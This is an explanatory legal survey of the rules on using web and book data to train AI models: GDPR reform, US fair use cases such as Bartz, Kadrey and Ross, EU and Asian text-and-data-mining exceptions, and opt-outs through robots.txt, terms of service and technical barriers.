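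The Meta and X cases are an imperfect guide to scraping because both companies used posts from their own platforms, a situation the EDPB's guidelines do not cover. Meta could notify its users inside the app and offer them a form. A developer that scrapes the bridge report cannot reach the resident this way, and the Cologne ruling does not show that the balancing test would have the same result.

Regulators outside Europe have also secured changes more often than they have imposed large fines. In July 2024 Brazil's data protection authority ordered Meta to stop training on Brazilian users' posts or pay a daily fine of 50,000 reais. It lifted the order at the end of August, after Meta agreed to notify users, make it easier to object, and exclude minors' accounts. South Korea's regulator fined OpenAI 3.6 million won, less than $3,000, in 2023 for failing to report a data leak on time. It addressed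 training in March 2024, when it recommended that several large developers do more to remove identifiers such as resident registration numbers from web text.

### The Digital Omnibus

The EU may soon amend the GDPR to address when personal data may be used to train AI. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. According to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a new Article 88c would have established legitimate interest as a basis for developing and operating AI. A new Article 9(2)(k) would have allowed sensitive data that appears incidentally in training data.

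Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that member states rejected Article 88c in a compromise text dated 15 April 2026. But on 21 October, they agreed a negotiating position that brings the article back as Article 88bis, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

Under the text described in Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), companies could process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent. People would keep the right to object, and developers would need safeguards whichever legal basis they used. Sensitive data could be present only incidentally and as a residue. A developer that found some would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's output and away from third parties. This would replace the EDPB's analogy with a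 written exception. Slaughter and May's *Caught in the web* suggests that the measures in the EDPB's draft could then serve as a reference for the safeguards.

Another change could affect developers who buy data. The Council would keep the current definition of personal data, but a new Article 25a would treat pseudonymised data as non-personal when held by a third party that cannot identify the people behind it. The GDPR would apply again if that party passed the data to someone who could identify them.

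Critics and supporters disagree about how much Article 88bis would change. The Vienna privacy organisation noyb, in *AI* (2026), calls it a "digital expropriation" and argues that it would presume companies' interests to prevail whenever they use data in the context of AI. noyb adds that the safeguards in the text merely repeat existing duties. Cornelißen reads the article more narrowly because it refers to the ordinary legitimate interest ground, which includes the balancing test. On this reading, the article would mainly confirm what developers already do. If noyb is right, the article would remove the condition on which the EDPB's examples depend. The negotiators could settle the matter by adding a sentence stating that the balancing test still applies in each case.

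Governments also disagreed about the sensitive-data exception. The presidency of the Council of the EU, which chairs the Council's negotiations, proposed limiting the exception to incidental and residual processing. Latvia objected in written comments that an exception for a single technology undermines the GDPR's principle of treating all technologies alike.

Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the final position, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026). But the German vote is weak evidence of opposition to AI training. Cornelißen reports that Germany's main complaints included poor protection of trade secrets, and noyb counts Germany among the supporters of the AI clause.

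None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and only then can it start negotiating the final text with the Council and the Commission. Until they agree, a developer that crawls European pages has to justify its processing under the existing GDPR.

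## Copying for training under United States fair use

Copyright raises the separate question of whether a developer may copy the bridge report itself. The United States has no statute on AI training, so a developer without a licence relies on fair use, a defence the developer has to prove.

### Four factors and three acts

The Copyright Act lists four factors, which a judge weighs together:

1. **The purpose and character of the use**, including whether it is commercial. Judges ask above all whether the use is "transformative", meaning that it has a further purpose or a different character from the original. The newspaper published its article to inform readers about a bridge, and the developer copies it to extract patterns of language. Rights holders reply that a model which writes news ends up serving the same purpose.
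2. **The nature of the work.** A novel gets stronger protection than a news report. This factor rarely decides a case.
3. **The amount used.** Training copies whole works, which would normally count against the developer, but judges also ask how much the purpose required and how much of the work reaches the public.
4. **The effect on the potential market for the work, or on its value.** Training could do harm through output that replaces the article, through a flood of competing writing or through lost licence fees. Judges disagree about which of these count.

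A developer acquires a copy of a work, trains a model on it and offers the model, which produces output. A court can find that one of these acts is fair use and another is not.

The main rulings come from three disputes. Federal judges in San Francisco decided *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta* two days apart in June 2025. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia, decided *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* on 29 September 2026. The table shows which side each fair use factor favoured.

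| Use | Purpose | Nature | Amount | Market | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic trains on books | Anthropic | Authors | Anthropic | Anthropic | Fair use |
| Anthropic scans books it bought | Anthropic | Authors | Anthropic | Neutral | Fair use |
| Anthropic keeps a library of pirated books | Authors | Authors | Authors | Authors | Not fair use |
| Meta trains on books | Meta | Authors | Meta | Meta, for lack of evidence | Fair use on the evidence presented |
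| Ross trains a legal search engine | Thomson Reuters | Ross, slightly | Thomson Reuters | Thomson Reuters | Not fair use |

### Acquiring the copy

Anthropic first downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books from collections such as Library Genesis. Later it bought millions of print books, many of them used, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. It kept the pirated and scanned files in a central library and drew training sets from it. The library also included books Anthropic had decided not to train on.

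Judge William Alsup treated Anthropic's book library and its model training as separate uses. He found the scanning fair because each scan replaced a paper copy that Anthropic owned, and the company did not share the scans. He ruled that the pirated copies were not fair use. Anthropic could have bought those books, and planning to train on some of them did not excuse taking them. Buying a copy later would not remove liability, though it might reduce the damages.

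That left a trial over the pirated library. American law allows damages of $750 to $30,000 for each infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Anthropic settled in September 2025 for $1.5 billion, which covers 482,460 works at about $3,100 each before legal fees. Damages for the same works would have been about $360 million at the $750 minimum and about $72 billion at the wilful maximum.

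The list is much shorter than seven million partly because the files contained duplicates and partly because a book qualified only if someone had registered its copyright in time. Anthropic also agreed to destroy the pirated files. The settlement releases the company from claims over past conduct, but not from claims about output, and it doesn't license future training.

*AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) dates the approval of Anthropic's settlement to July 2026 and calls the settlement a benchmark for developers that train on unlicensed material. That description is misleading, since Judge Alsup had already ruled for Anthropic on training and the company paid because of how it had acquired the books.

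In *Kadrey*, Judge Vince Chhabria took a different view of piracy and judged Meta's downloading of pirated books together with the training it was for. Meta had tried to license books for its Llama models, found that publishers often did not hold the necessary rights, and downloaded the books from pirate libraries instead. Chhabria thought the pirated source could still count against Meta if it showed bad faith or helped the pirate sites, but the authors suing Meta had not shown that it helped the sites. He left open a separate claim that Meta had also uploaded parts of the books to other people by using a file-sharing protocol.

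A developer that used a pirate site might still win on fair use under Chhabria's approach if its purpose was good enough, but it almost certainly would not under Alsup's. *Bartz* settled before an appeals court could choose between the two approaches.

### Training and competition from new works

Both judges found the training itself highly transformative. Alsup compared it to teaching schoolchildren to write. The children may grow up to write competing books, but copyright does not protect authors from that kind of competition.

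Chhabria rejected the comparison between training a model and teaching schoolchildren, because a model can produce an endless supply of books at almost no cost and a class of schoolchildren cannot. He proposed a theory, now called market dilution, that a model may generate so many competing works that people buy fewer of the originals, even if no generated work copies a protected sentence. He expected the harm to vary, since readers of a famous novelist may not accept a substitute, but generated books could take much of the market for ordinary romance or spy novels.

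An author who relies on market dilution has to prove that the model can write books of the relevant kind, that readers buy them in place of human ones, and that copying protected books contributed to the result. The last is the hardest to prove, because a model trained only on other text might write nearly as well. Researchers have tried to measure how much training on books adds to a model's abilities, and their results bear on that question.

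The 13 authors in *Kadrey* hardly raised dilution and offered no meaningful evidence of it. Meta's expert found no effect on the sales of their books. Chhabria therefore ruled for Meta, but wrote that the ruling established only that these plaintiffs had made the wrong arguments, not that Meta's training was lawful. In his view, training on copyrighted works without permission will be illegal in many circumstances.

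The objection to market dilution is that copyright protects an author's expression, not a share of the market. A writer who learns the craft from thrillers and then outsells their authors owes them nothing. Judge Chhabria's answer relies on the statute, under which courts consider the effect of "the use" on the market. Here the use is copying entire books, and the thriller writer did not have to copy any. This seems a sound reading of the text, but it would make the legality of copying a book depend on sales of works that do not resemble it.

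The US Copyright Office took a view closer to Chhabria's than to Alsup's in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3: Generative AI Training*, released in a pre-publication version in May 2025. The Office placed training on a spectrum, with non-commercial research that does not reproduce the works in its output likely to be fair. It considered commercial use of vast numbers of works to produce competing content to be beyond established fair use, especially if the developer gained access illegally. The Office accepted dilution as a kind of market harm but acknowledged that this was "uncharted territory". It thought that knowingly using pirated sources should weigh against a developer but not be decisive by itself. Courts may find the report persuasive, but it does not bind them.

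### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service. Its editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in a court's opinion. Ross Intelligence, a startup, built a competing search engine that answered questions with passages from about ten million judicial opinions, which anyone may copy.

Ross needed examples of questions matched with good answers. Its contractor wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions, rated great, good, topical or irrelevant. The contractor's writers based thousands of the questions on Westlaw headnotes, and most of the "great" passages were ones Westlaw had linked to those headnotes. Ross trained its system on the memos.

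Judge Stephanos Bibas (2025) ruled for Thomson Reuters, revising his own 2023 decision, which had left most of the dispute to a jury. Ross appealed, and the three appeal judges affirmed. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote their opinion, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*. The judges held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross's use was not fair, because Ross "aspired to be a direct competitor" and used the material for "a highly similar purpose". The ruling covers the 2,243 headnotes for which Bibas had found that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying.

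Ross argued that nobody outside the company saw the headnotes, since its users received only passages from public opinions. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, the judges accepted that training was "arguably" a slightly different use but considered its purpose. Both Westlaw and Ross used the headnotes to help people find law, so the judges called Ross's use "minimally transformative, at best".

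The judges rejected two comparisons because Ross did not need to copy the headnotes. Google had scanned whole libraries to build a book search, which served a different purpose from reading and could send people to buy the books. Software companies had copied code they needed to make programs work together. Ross could have written its questions from the free opinions but used the headnotes because they were quicker, and the judges wrote that "unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying."

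The appeal judges were also stricter than Bibas about the amount taken. He had counted this factor, the third, in Ross's favor because Ross never showed the headnotes to the public. On appeal, Ross pointed out that it had taken only 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, or about 22,000, many of which the ruling does not cover. The judges replied that each headnote is a complete work and that Ross had needed none of them.

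The ruling is narrower than some summaries suggest. Montgomery-Reeves described the dispute as "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and noted that Ross's system was not generative, since it only returned existing text. The decision binds federal trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands, but most suits against developers of generative models are in California and New York. In April 2026 the Third Circuit also found that UpCodes, a searchable database of building codes, was probably making fair use of copyrighted technical standards that it republished word for word, so the Ross ruling does not show that the court is hostile to copying in general. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* explains that UpCodes had the distinct purpose of telling people what the law is, and that the standards' owner had not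 proved that it lost its market.

It is less clear how much the distinction between generative and non-generative AI should matter. In *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, Sag (2025) criticised Bibas for setting generative AI aside without explaining what distinguished it. Courts had earlier excused plagiarism detectors and the digitising of libraries for text analysis, and those systems, like Ross's search engine, don't write anything. If a system that outputs none of the copied text can still infringe, a developer whose model sometimes outputs it has reason for concern. But unlike Ross's search engine, a general model has many purposes besides replacing any one source.

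Rights holders and their critics disagree about the ruling in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*. The Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, published Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026). In *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), Authors Alliance calls the ruling a disservice to fair use and argues that the judges misapplied merger, the doctrine that copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways.

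### Whether a market for licences defeats fair use

Mills reports that the Third Circuit ruled out fair use wherever a licensing market for training data exists or is emerging. Montgomery-Reeves's statement of the holding contains no such rule, and in Brinsa's account Ross lost on the fourth factor because it was building a substitute in Westlaw's own market. The rule is still worth examining, because rights holders argue for something close to it. Their argument runs as follows:

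1. The fourth factor covers harm to a work's *potential* market as well as to its existing sales.
2. That market includes licence fees for uses that owners commonly license or are likely to license soon.
3. Some AI developers already pay publishers for training data, so training is such a use.
4. A developer that copies without paying deprives the owner of a fee.
5. The fourth factor therefore favours the owner, and it carries enough weight to defeat the defence.

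Critics call step 4 circular. The owner loses a fee only if the developer needed permission, and the developer needed permission only if the copying was not fair use, so the step assumes what the argument is meant to prove. The same reasoning would also count against every fair use defendant, since any of them could have offered to pay, including a reviewer who quotes a novel to attack it.

Counting lost licence fees as market harm can be circular, since a fee is owed only if the use is not fair, and courts have long tried to limit which fees count. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), an appeals court in New York counted lost fees against an oil company whose scientists photocopied journal articles, because a working system for licensing such copies already existed. The court considered only lost fees from markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed".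 The Copyright Office reasons similarly about training. If licences are available to meet developers' needs, unlicensed copying should count against them, and if licensing proves impossible for some kind of work, there is no licensing market to harm.

This solves only part of the problem. Developers may buy licences because they fear being sued or want clean files and fast access. Deals made for those reasons don't show that the law required a licence. If courts treated them as proof, a cautious developer's payment could take away another developer's fair use defence.

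*Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley* (2006) set a second, stronger limit on counting lost licensing fees as market harm. The Second Circuit let a publisher print reduced-size concert posters in an illustrated history, and refused to count the lost fees because the use was transformative. A copyright owner cannot claim a transformative market merely by offering to license it. On this view, a court must decide whether the use is transformative, under the first fair use factor, before it can decide whether the lost fees count.

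That largely explains why the judges seem to disagree. Alsup and Chhabria both found training transformative and refused to count lost licence fees. Bibas found Ross's use not transformative, and wrote that "the effect on a potential market for AI training data is enough". He also put the burden of proof on Ross. Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025) notes that Ross had not produced enough evidence that no such market might develop. Few defendants could prove that. A theory of lost fees also fits the facts poorly, because Ross had asked for a licence and Thomson Reuters refused on the ground that Ross was a competitor. Harm to the market for Westlaw subscriptions is a much firmer basis for the result.

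The circularity objection is therefore strong against a general rule that licensing markets defeat fair use. It is weaker when a developer's product does the same job as the source, but that developer is likely to lose anyway because the product can replace the source in the market.

### Output and the cases against OpenAI

Neither San Francisco ruling protects a developer whose model reproduces its training data. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* did not allege that Claude's output infringed their books, and Anthropic had put filters between the model and its users. In *Kadrey*, even prompts designed to extract text produced no more than about 50 words of any plaintiff's book.

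Output is more prominent in the litigation against OpenAI in New York. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, citing output that repeated long passages of its articles almost word for word. In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein allowed the main copyright claims to go ahead, including the claim that OpenAI contributed to infringement by its users. That October he also refused to dismiss a group of authors' claim about output. He thought a reasonable jury could find one example, ChatGPT's summary of George R. R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones*, too similar to the novel. The claim matters because a filter that blocks only exact quotations would not block such a summary.

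Stein did not decide in either ruling whether the copying was fair use. Williams (2026) reported in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* on 5 November that American courts had still not settled whether AI companies may train on copyrighted work. Plaintiffs continue to file new suits. According to Mills, Canadian news publishers sued Anthropic in October 2026, alleging among other things that it bypassed technical protections.

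### Consequences for collecting web data

So far, how a developer obtained its copies has mattered more than how many it took. Anthropic scanned millions of books it had bought, trained on them, and won on both the scanning and the training. Ross used a tiny share of Westlaw and lost. The appeal judges also noted that Ross had tried to get into Westlaw with an investor's login, after being told that this broke the terms, and through employees who hid whom they worked for. They thought this counted against Ross, to whatever extent good faith still matters in fair use.

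Broad collection increases the damages a developer could owe if the collection is unlawful. Statutory damages in the United States are set per work, so a developer that unlawfully collects a million registered works faces a million separate awards. If courts accept the theory of market dilution, breadth may also become part of the harm, because a model trained on every romance novel is better able to flood the market for romance novels than a model trained on ten.

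Neither *Bartz* nor *Kadrey* concerned ordinary web pages, which developers do not buy and usually do not pirate. The newspaper's server sends the bridge report to anyone who requests it, so fetching it with a crawler looks more like reading it than like downloading a book from Library Genesis. This changes if the crawler bypassed a paywall or the page was an unauthorised copy. A broad crawl picks up pirated novels and republished articles, and deduplication may keep the unauthorised copy and discard the original. A developer that downloads a ready-made dataset may not know it contains such copies. Under American law, ignorance can reduce the damages but does not excuse infringement, so a developer that wants to rely on Alsup's distinction needs a record of where each copy came from.

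## Text and data mining exceptions in Europe and Asia

European copyright law gives authors control over copying, including temporary and partial copying, and lists exceptions rather than providing a general defence like fair use. Philipp Hacker's *Copyright, AI, and the Future of Internet Search before the CJEU* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) cites an earlier ruling that even eleven words can count as a copy if they show originality. A developer that downloads the bridge report and splits it into tokens therefore needs a licence or an exception, and developers rely on the exceptions for text and data mining.

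The EU's 2019 copyright directive (Directive 2019/790) defines text and data mining in Article 2(2) as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital form" to generate information, including but not limited to patterns, trends and correlations. A program that searches thousands of medical papers for genes that appear alongside a disease clearly fits this definition.

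### Articles 3 and 4

Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as libraries and museums, copy works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them. Rights holders can't opt out, even by contract. A research organisation is a university, institute or similar body whose main goal is research. It must also be non-profit, reinvest all its profits in research or serve a state-recognised public-interest mission. A body does not qualify if a company with decisive influence over it gets preferential access to its results. The term "scientific research" is vaguer, and Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Mission without definition no more?* finds little in EU legislation that formally defines it.

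Article 4 lets anyone, including companies that mine for profit, mine a work if it is lawfully accessible and the rights holder has not expressly reserved the right to mine it. For online content, the directive gives machine-readable means as an example of how to reserve that right. If a newspaper reserves its rights properly, a commercial developer needs a licence to copy its articles for mining, but a university can still copy them for research under Article 3.

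### Whether training counts as mining

The directive dates from 2019, and its drafters probably weren't thinking of chatbots. Hacker argues that training a generative model still fits the definition of text and data mining, because it is an automated analysis of text that generates information, encoded in the model's parameters. The directive's preamble also says that mining can lead to new applications and technologies.

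The EU AI Act of 2024 supports this reading. It requires providers of general-purpose models to identify and respect reservations under Article 4(3), as the law firm Hannes Snellman explains. That duty would make little sense if Article 4 had nothing to do with training. Even if the duty concerns only collecting and cleaning data, which may be mining even if training is not, it would be odd to permit those steps and forbid training, since developers collect the data in order to train on it.

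The case for reading the exceptions more narrowly rests on what generative models do after training. A language model can produce text that competes with its sources, unlike a program that finds genes in medical papers. EU copyright exceptions must pass a three-step test: they may apply only in special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work, and must not unreasonably prejudice the rights holder's legitimate interests. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* (2025) argues that generative uses fail this test, and treats output that can replace the original as relevant to it.

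Some scholars think training may not need an exception. In *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, a Google-funded study, Bonadio and Guadamuz (2026) argue that training is not reproduction as such, and that Article 4 would cover it anyway where rightsholders have not opted out.

### Like Company v Google

The first case on generative AI to reach the EU's Court of Justice involves Google's chatbot Gemini and Like Company, a Hungarian publisher that runs a free, ad-funded news site about Lake Balaton. In July 2023 the site reported that a singer wanted to bring dolphins to an aquarium at the lake. When a user later asked Gemini to summarise the article, its answer gave the exact dimensions of a pool and mentioned local critics, neither of which appeared in the article. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that the publisher does not claim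 copyright in its articles, but relies on a separate right that protects press publishers against the online use of their publications.

A Budapest court referred four questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union, two of them on training. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an independent adviser to the Court, delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. He advised the judges to declare the training questions inadmissible, because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles and because training is not an "online use" of a press publication. According to the Court's press release, *Abogado General Szpunar* (2026), he added for completeness that the mining exception generally permits training on protected works. In the full text, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he cautions that some of his views on hypothetical matters are only provisional.

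Unlike Bonadio and Guadamuz, Szpunar holds that using works for training involves reproducing them. He also considers whether the trained model is itself a copy. He then interprets the exception in light of its wording, context and purpose, and concludes that it covers the copying.

In his opinion, Szpunar finds that the three-step test does not require a different reading. He treats training as a special case and sees neither a conflict with normal exploitation nor unreasonable prejudice to rights holders. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, lists Szpunar's claims about the market. Szpunar says that a market for training licences already exists and that free training would reduce the revenue from it, but also that negotiating licences one by one would be expensive and that copyright does not protect anyone from competition as such.

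The last of these claims is close to Judge Alsup's view in the American case against Anthropic, and leaves little room for Judge Chhabria's theory of market dilution. Szpunar's result is easier to defend in Europe than it would be in the United States. Article 4 lets publishers opt out and then charge for permission, so a publisher that loses fees has, at least in theory, chosen not to ask for them.

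Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EuGH-Gutachten* that, in Szpunar's reading, the exception does not allow developers to use obviously illegal sources, such as pirate libraries, or to get around technical protection measures. Rights holders can opt out through robots.txt, including by listing Google-Extended there to refuse Google's AI training. Terms of use might also be enough if current crawlers can reliably interpret them. Szpunar's reading is stricter about sources than Chhabria's ruling for Meta.

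Szpunar focuses mostly on Gemini's answers, which draw on web pages the chatbot retrieves in real time. An answer may repeat an article's facts, but it can infringe the publisher's right if the chatbot bypassed a paywall or a block on scraping, or if the answer follows the article's wording so closely that the user no longer needs the original.

The opinion does not bind the Court. AFP's *La justice européenne appelée à trancher sur les atteintes à la presse* (2026) reported that the judges usually follow such opinions and that a judgment was expected within six months. If they follow this one completely, they will reject the training questions as inadmissible and leave the law on training unsettled.

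That might suit the European Copyright Society, a group of copyright scholars. In May 2026, before the opinion, Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues (2026), in *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, urged the Court to be cautious. They called the Budapest court's questions "factually murky" for confusing chatbots, language models and search engines. They feared that a rash ruling would push Europe towards a licensing economy in which mostly foreign multinationals sell AI as a service, while creators still lack control and a fair share of the revenue.

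### Whether publishers can bargain

An opt-out is worth money only if the developer would rather pay than do without the work. Szpunar writes that publishers who can block scraping and sue over answers in which their work is recognisable are in "a strong bargaining position", because chatbots need press articles to answer questions about the news. Schrepel objects that Szpunar assumes this without showing it. He counted 34 points in Szpunar's opinion that state a premise about the market, 18 of them without a source, and notes that it cites none of the five competition authorities that have examined dealings between publishers and Google since 2020.

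Schrepel's main argument relies on a fact from the opinion. Google's bots collect pages for both its search engine and its chatbot, so a publisher that blocks them may disappear from search results and lose most of its readers. If Google loses one publisher, it can base its answers on another publisher's pages.

The passage Schrepel criticizes is about live answers. His objection is weaker for training, because a site can block Google-Extended without blocking the search crawler. But the second half of the argument also applies to training, since the facts in a withheld article often reach a model through other sources. A small publisher that opts out may earn nothing, while the owner of a large and unusual archive has more to sell.

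Public authorities could help with the negotiations. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026) summarises Szpunar's opinion of 19 November 2026 on a Belgian law about payments to publishers and artists. In his view, a member state may have an authority supervise talks between publishers and online platforms and make the platforms disclose the information needed to set a price, as long as both sides remain free to walk away. Publishers would learn more about what their articles are worth to a platform, but some would still depend on Google for readers.

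### LAION and the Hamburg courts

The German nonprofit LAION published a dataset of nearly six billion image links with descriptions, which developers used to train image generators. To build it, LAION's software downloaded each image and checked whether the description matched. In 2021, the software downloaded a photograph by Robert Kneschke from a stock photo agency's site. The agency's terms of use, written in ordinary English, prohibited automated programs. Kneschke sued LAION over the download.

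The Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION against Kneschke on 27 September 2024. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *EU copyright law roundup third trimester of 2024* (2024) calls this probably the first EU decision on the mining exceptions that is relevant to AI. The court applied Germany's version of Article 3. It accepted that building a dataset can be scientific research even if it is only a first step towards new knowledge, and it gave weight to LAION's decision to publish the dataset for free. Companies' use of the dataset did not change its purpose. Kneschke pointed to LAION's links with AI companies, but did not show that any of them had both decisive influence over LAION and preferential access to its results.

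Article 3 allows no opt-out, so the judges didn't need to decide whether the agency's terms were a valid one. They still said they were inclined to treat a reservation in ordinary language as machine-readable. According to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Kneschke vs. LAION*, the prevailing view was the opposite and favoured signals such as robots.txt and metadata.

The Higher Regional Court in Hamburg dismissed Kneschke's appeal on 10 December 2025. It held that both exceptions protected LAION. In its view, the agency's terms were not a machine-readable reservation, because Kneschke had not shown that software available in 2021 could interpret them. The court allowed a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

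The appeal court and Szpunar both tie the validity of an opt-out to what crawlers can interpret. This is sensible, but it means the same sentence in a site's terms could be ineffective in 2021 and binding a few years later. A developer would need to know when it copied each page and what software could interpret at the time. The approach also helps only people who control a website. Garrigues, a Spanish law firm, points out that robots.txt is useless for a picture that circulates as a file or through marketplaces. Kneschke's photograph was on an agency's site, and the agency wrote the site's terms.

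The rulings on research do not cover commercial developers who later train on the same material. LAION's dataset contains links, so a company that trains on the pictures has to download them itself. Downloading them is a new act of copying, so a commercial developer must rely on Article 4 and respect opt-outs. The same applies to a company that downloads a text corpus from a university, since it makes its own copy of every article.

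### Exceptions outside the EU

Other countries have chosen different combinations of freedom, refusal and payment.

| Rule | Covers commercial training? | Can a rights holder refuse? | Main condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU, Article 3 | No | No | Research body with lawful access |
| EU, Article 4 | Yes, on Szpunar's reading | Yes | Lawful access and no reservation |
| Japan, Article 30-4 | Yes | No | No purpose of enjoying the work, no unreasonable harm to its owner |
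| Singapore, section 244 | Yes | No | Lawful access |
| United Kingdom, section 29A | No | No | Non-commercial research with lawful access |
| India, proposed licence | Yes | No | Lawful access and payment of royalties |

Japan's Article 30-4, in force since 2019, allows copying when the purpose is not to enjoy the work. A person who reads a report enjoys it in the legal sense, but a program that extracts statistical patterns from it does not. Guidance that Japan's culture agency issued in 2024 narrows the exception somewhat. Training a model to reproduce the expression of particular works counts as having enjoyment as a purpose, so the article does not protect it. Copying a database that its owner sells for data analysis may also fall outside the exception, because it may cause the owner unreasonable harm. Even so, Project DISCO, a blog from a technology trade association, counts Japan's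 rules among the most permissive in the world.

Singapore's 2021 Copyright Act permits copying for "computational data analysis", even if a contract, such as a website's terms of use, forbids it. The exception requires lawful access, so it doesn't cover a developer that gets around a paywall.

The United Kingdom has had an exception for non-commercial research since 2014. In December 2024 the government proposed adding a commercial exception with an opt-out, much like Article 4, and many writers and musicians objected. In its March 2026 reports, the government said it no longer had a preferred option. The 2014 exception therefore still applies, and commercial developers who copy works in Britain for training generally need a licence.

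In December 2025 an Indian government committee proposed a compulsory licence, which has not become law. Developers could train on any work they had lawfully accessed, and would pay a share of their revenue to a central body that distributes it to rights holders. This would avoid millions of separate negotiations. Hacker favours something similar for Europe, either a statutory royalty or a lump-sum levy. The drawback is that authors who object to AI training on principle would be paid but could not refuse.

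### When training moves abroad

Copyright is territorial, so the law of the country where the copying happens determines whether it is lawful. MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025) explains that training abroad falls under local copyright rules even if the developer later releases the model in Europe. A developer could copy Hungarian news sites to servers in Japan, train a model there and offer it to users in Budapest.

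Getty Images ran into this problem in London when it sued Stability AI for training an image generator on its photographs. It dropped that claim during the trial in 2025 because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. Szpunar's opinion also addresses whether EU law can protect works against training outside the Union. Guadamuz (2026) reports in *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright?* that Szpunar had already raised the place of training and the applicable law at the hearing.

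The AI Act tries to close the gap. Recital 106, part of its preamble, implies that anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU must comply with EU copyright rules wherever the training took place. The copyright scholar João Pedro Quintais told MLex that this creates more confusion than clarity. A recital helps to interpret a law but does not create duties by itself. Even if regulators can penalise a developer that ignores opt-outs abroad, the newspaper may not be able to sue the developer for infringement.

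A strict rule that governs only copying within one country will probably change little in what the largest models learn, because their developers can choose where to train and can access websites from anywhere. The rule mainly restricts universities, public institutes and small companies that cannot move. *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief funded by Meta, argues that restrictive countries give up the chance to develop AI that understands their own language and culture. For web text, such rules affect who builds the models, since a foreign company can scrape Hungarian pages and teach its model Hungarian, whatever Hungarian law says about copying in Hungary.

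Biga is more persuasive on archives that are not yet online. Someone usually has to scan a library's old newspapers in the country where the library is, so local law applies. If that law makes scanning too risky, no model anywhere will learn from those newspapers.

Rules that apply to selling a model reach further than rules that apply to copying. A developer that wants European customers may find it cheaper to keep opted-out pages out of one worldwide corpus than to train a separate model for Europe. An opt-out by a Hungarian newspaper would then also affect the model sold in Tokyo. India's proposed royalty also depends on revenue, but it would raise what developers pay while leaving them free to train on the same pages.

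## Refusing collection through robots.txt, terms of service and technical barriers

A newspaper that wants to keep its bridge report out of training corpora can ask crawlers to stay away in robots.txt, forbid copying in its terms of service, or withhold the page with a technical barrier such as a login, a paywall, a CAPTCHA or software that detects bots. A crawler can ignore both robots.txt and the terms of service, but the newspaper can sue anyone who agreed to the terms and broke them.

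| Means of refusal | United States | EU copyright law, on Szpunar's reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| robots.txt | Little force by itself | Can opt a site out of commercial mining |
| Terms of service | Bind those who agreed or had notice, unless copyright law overrides the claim | Can opt a site out if current crawlers can reliably interpret them |
| Login, paywall, CAPTCHA, bot blocking | Getting around one may break copyright law's ban on circumvention; getting past a login may also break anti-hacking law | The mining exception does not cover a developer that gets around one |

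### Public pages and anti-hacking law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the American anti-hacking statute, penalises access to a computer "without authorization". The appeals court in *hiQ v. LinkedIn* reasoned in 2022 that public profiles require no authorisation, so LinkedIn's demand that hiQ stop made no difference. A scraper that gets past a password has a much weaker defence under the Act.

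hiQ lost on contract because it had agreed to LinkedIn's user agreement, which barred automated collection. The trial court also objected to the use of fake profiles. Ropes & Gray conclude that contract has become the main legal tool for controlling the scraping of public pages.

### Whether terms of service bind a crawler

American courts generally enforce terms that a visitor accepted by clicking a button. They are reluctant to enforce terms that a site only links to, unless the visitor knew or should have known of them. A crawler doesn't click to accept terms, but its operator may know them, especially after a letter from the newspaper's lawyers. Ropes & Gray also cites an argument by the scholars Chang and He that robots.txt can itself sometimes form a contract, or give the notice that a tort claim needs.

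Bright Data, a company that sells scraped data and scraping tools, won two important rulings in California in 2024. In January, Judge Edward Chen ruled against Meta because he read its terms as allowing people to scrape public pages while logged out. A platform can change this by rewriting its terms to forbid logged-out scraping.

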